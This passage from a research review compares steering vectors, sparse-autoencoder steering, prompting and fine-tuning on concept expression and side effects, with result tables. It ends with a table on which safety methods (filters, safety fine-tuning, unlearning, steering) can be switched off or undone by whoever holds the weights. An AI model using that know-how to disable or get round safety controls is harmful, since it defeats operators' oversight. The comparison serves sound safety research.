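This comparison was fair to steering because Wu and colleagues tuned each method's training separately and tried 14 strengths for every steering method. For each concept, they chose the best strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to adjust. They tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts on the smaller model, so its rank is less certain.

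The low score for sparse autoencoders is partly due to poor feature selection. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to choose and label the features and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark, though that would still leave sparse autoencoders behind prompting.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the cost in accuracy. They asked two Llama models 171 MMLU questions while pushing them towards each of 14 behaviours, such as being funny or misleading. Auto Steer, a commercial tool, chose the sparse autoencoder features and their strengths. A judge scored behaviour from 0 to 5:

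| Model and method | Behaviour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.78 | 64% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 66% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46% |
| Both | 3.86 | 53% |
| Llama 70B | 3.09 | 86% |
| Prompting | 3.11 | 87% |
| Auto Steer | 3.57 | 73% |
| Both | 3.33 | 79% |

Auto Steer greatly reduced accuracy, but the methods did not change behaviour equally. Prompting hardly changed the larger model's behaviour, so it was unlikely to reduce accuracy much. Sprejer and colleagues didn't test weaker steering or stronger prompts, so their results don't show which method loses less accuracy for the same change in behaviour.

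In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues come closer to answering that. They tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, with up to 14 strengths for each adjustable method. They averaged the scores for 11 side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusals and resistance to attacks. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects.

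The results below are for 50 concepts on the 2B model, except that full fine-tuning covered only 13. The first three columns give changes on the same scale from 0 to 2. The last shows how much of the overall benefit remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
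| Fixed one-line prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| A-PSR (gated steering at every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Mean-difference steering vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Prompting has the smallest losses, but several methods have a stronger effect, and an operator who needs that effect may accept the extra damage. Prompting's advantage also depends on careful wording, since the fixed prompt had a weaker effect and reduced relevance more. The simple mean-difference vector, which many safety studies use, does worse than a good prompt on every measure in the table. The ranking of families also depends on definitions, because Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, while Yang and colleagues count it as steering.

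The result depends little on how much weight each side effect gets. Yang and colleagues recomputed the average using a million random sets of weights for the side effects. In over 99.8% of cases on each model, no other method had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects than prompting. But they ran prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one setting each, so those methods have no trade-off curves. The judge's ratings are also noisy. In an earlier check by Wu and colleagues, the ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.58, about the same as the agreement between people.

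It is unclear how far these rankings apply to safety. The models had to mention a concept even where it didn't belong, so some loss of relevance was unavoidable. Suppression doesn't require irrelevant mentions, but it has to work when users try to defeat it, and a prompt may be easy to override. Prompting's side effects may also not be as small when it is used for suppression, since the most effective method in Diaconescu and colleagues' toxicity test was an instruction that also reduced accuracy the most.

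### How the families differ in use

An operator's choice also depends on practical differences that these scores don't capture:

| Family | Adjustable after release | Running cost | Typical place of damage | Can someone holding the weights switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Threshold | Under 1% to about 24% more compute | Harmless requests near a forbidden topic | Yes |
| Choosing among several answers | Number of answers | One full generation per answer | Answers that the scoring model overrates | Yes |
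| Image guidance | Strength, timing, unwanted concept | From about 1% more time to over three times as long | Ordinary pictures, unless a gate protects them | Yes |
| Safety instructions | Wording | A few more tokens to read | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Yes |
| Token reweighting | Strength | Often one or two extra models | Fluency, especially on risky prompts | Yes |
| Safety fine-tuning | Usually nothing | None | Reasoning and harmless requests | Not directly, but steering or retraining can weaken it |
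| Concept erasure | Nothing without a new edit | None | Related concepts | Not directly, but retraining can restore the concept |
| Data filtering | Nothing | None, but each setting needs a new model | Neighbouring subjects | No, they would have to teach the missing knowledge |
| Unlearning | Nothing without a new edit | None | Neighbouring subjects | Not directly, but light fine-tuning often restores the knowledge |
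| Steering vectors | Strength, layers, gate threshold | Usually a few percent at most | Accuracy first, then coherence | Yes |

If an operator can easily adjust a method after release, anyone with the weights can switch it off. This is true even of Safe Transformer, whose switch is part of the trained network, because whoever runs the model can fix the safety bit at 1.
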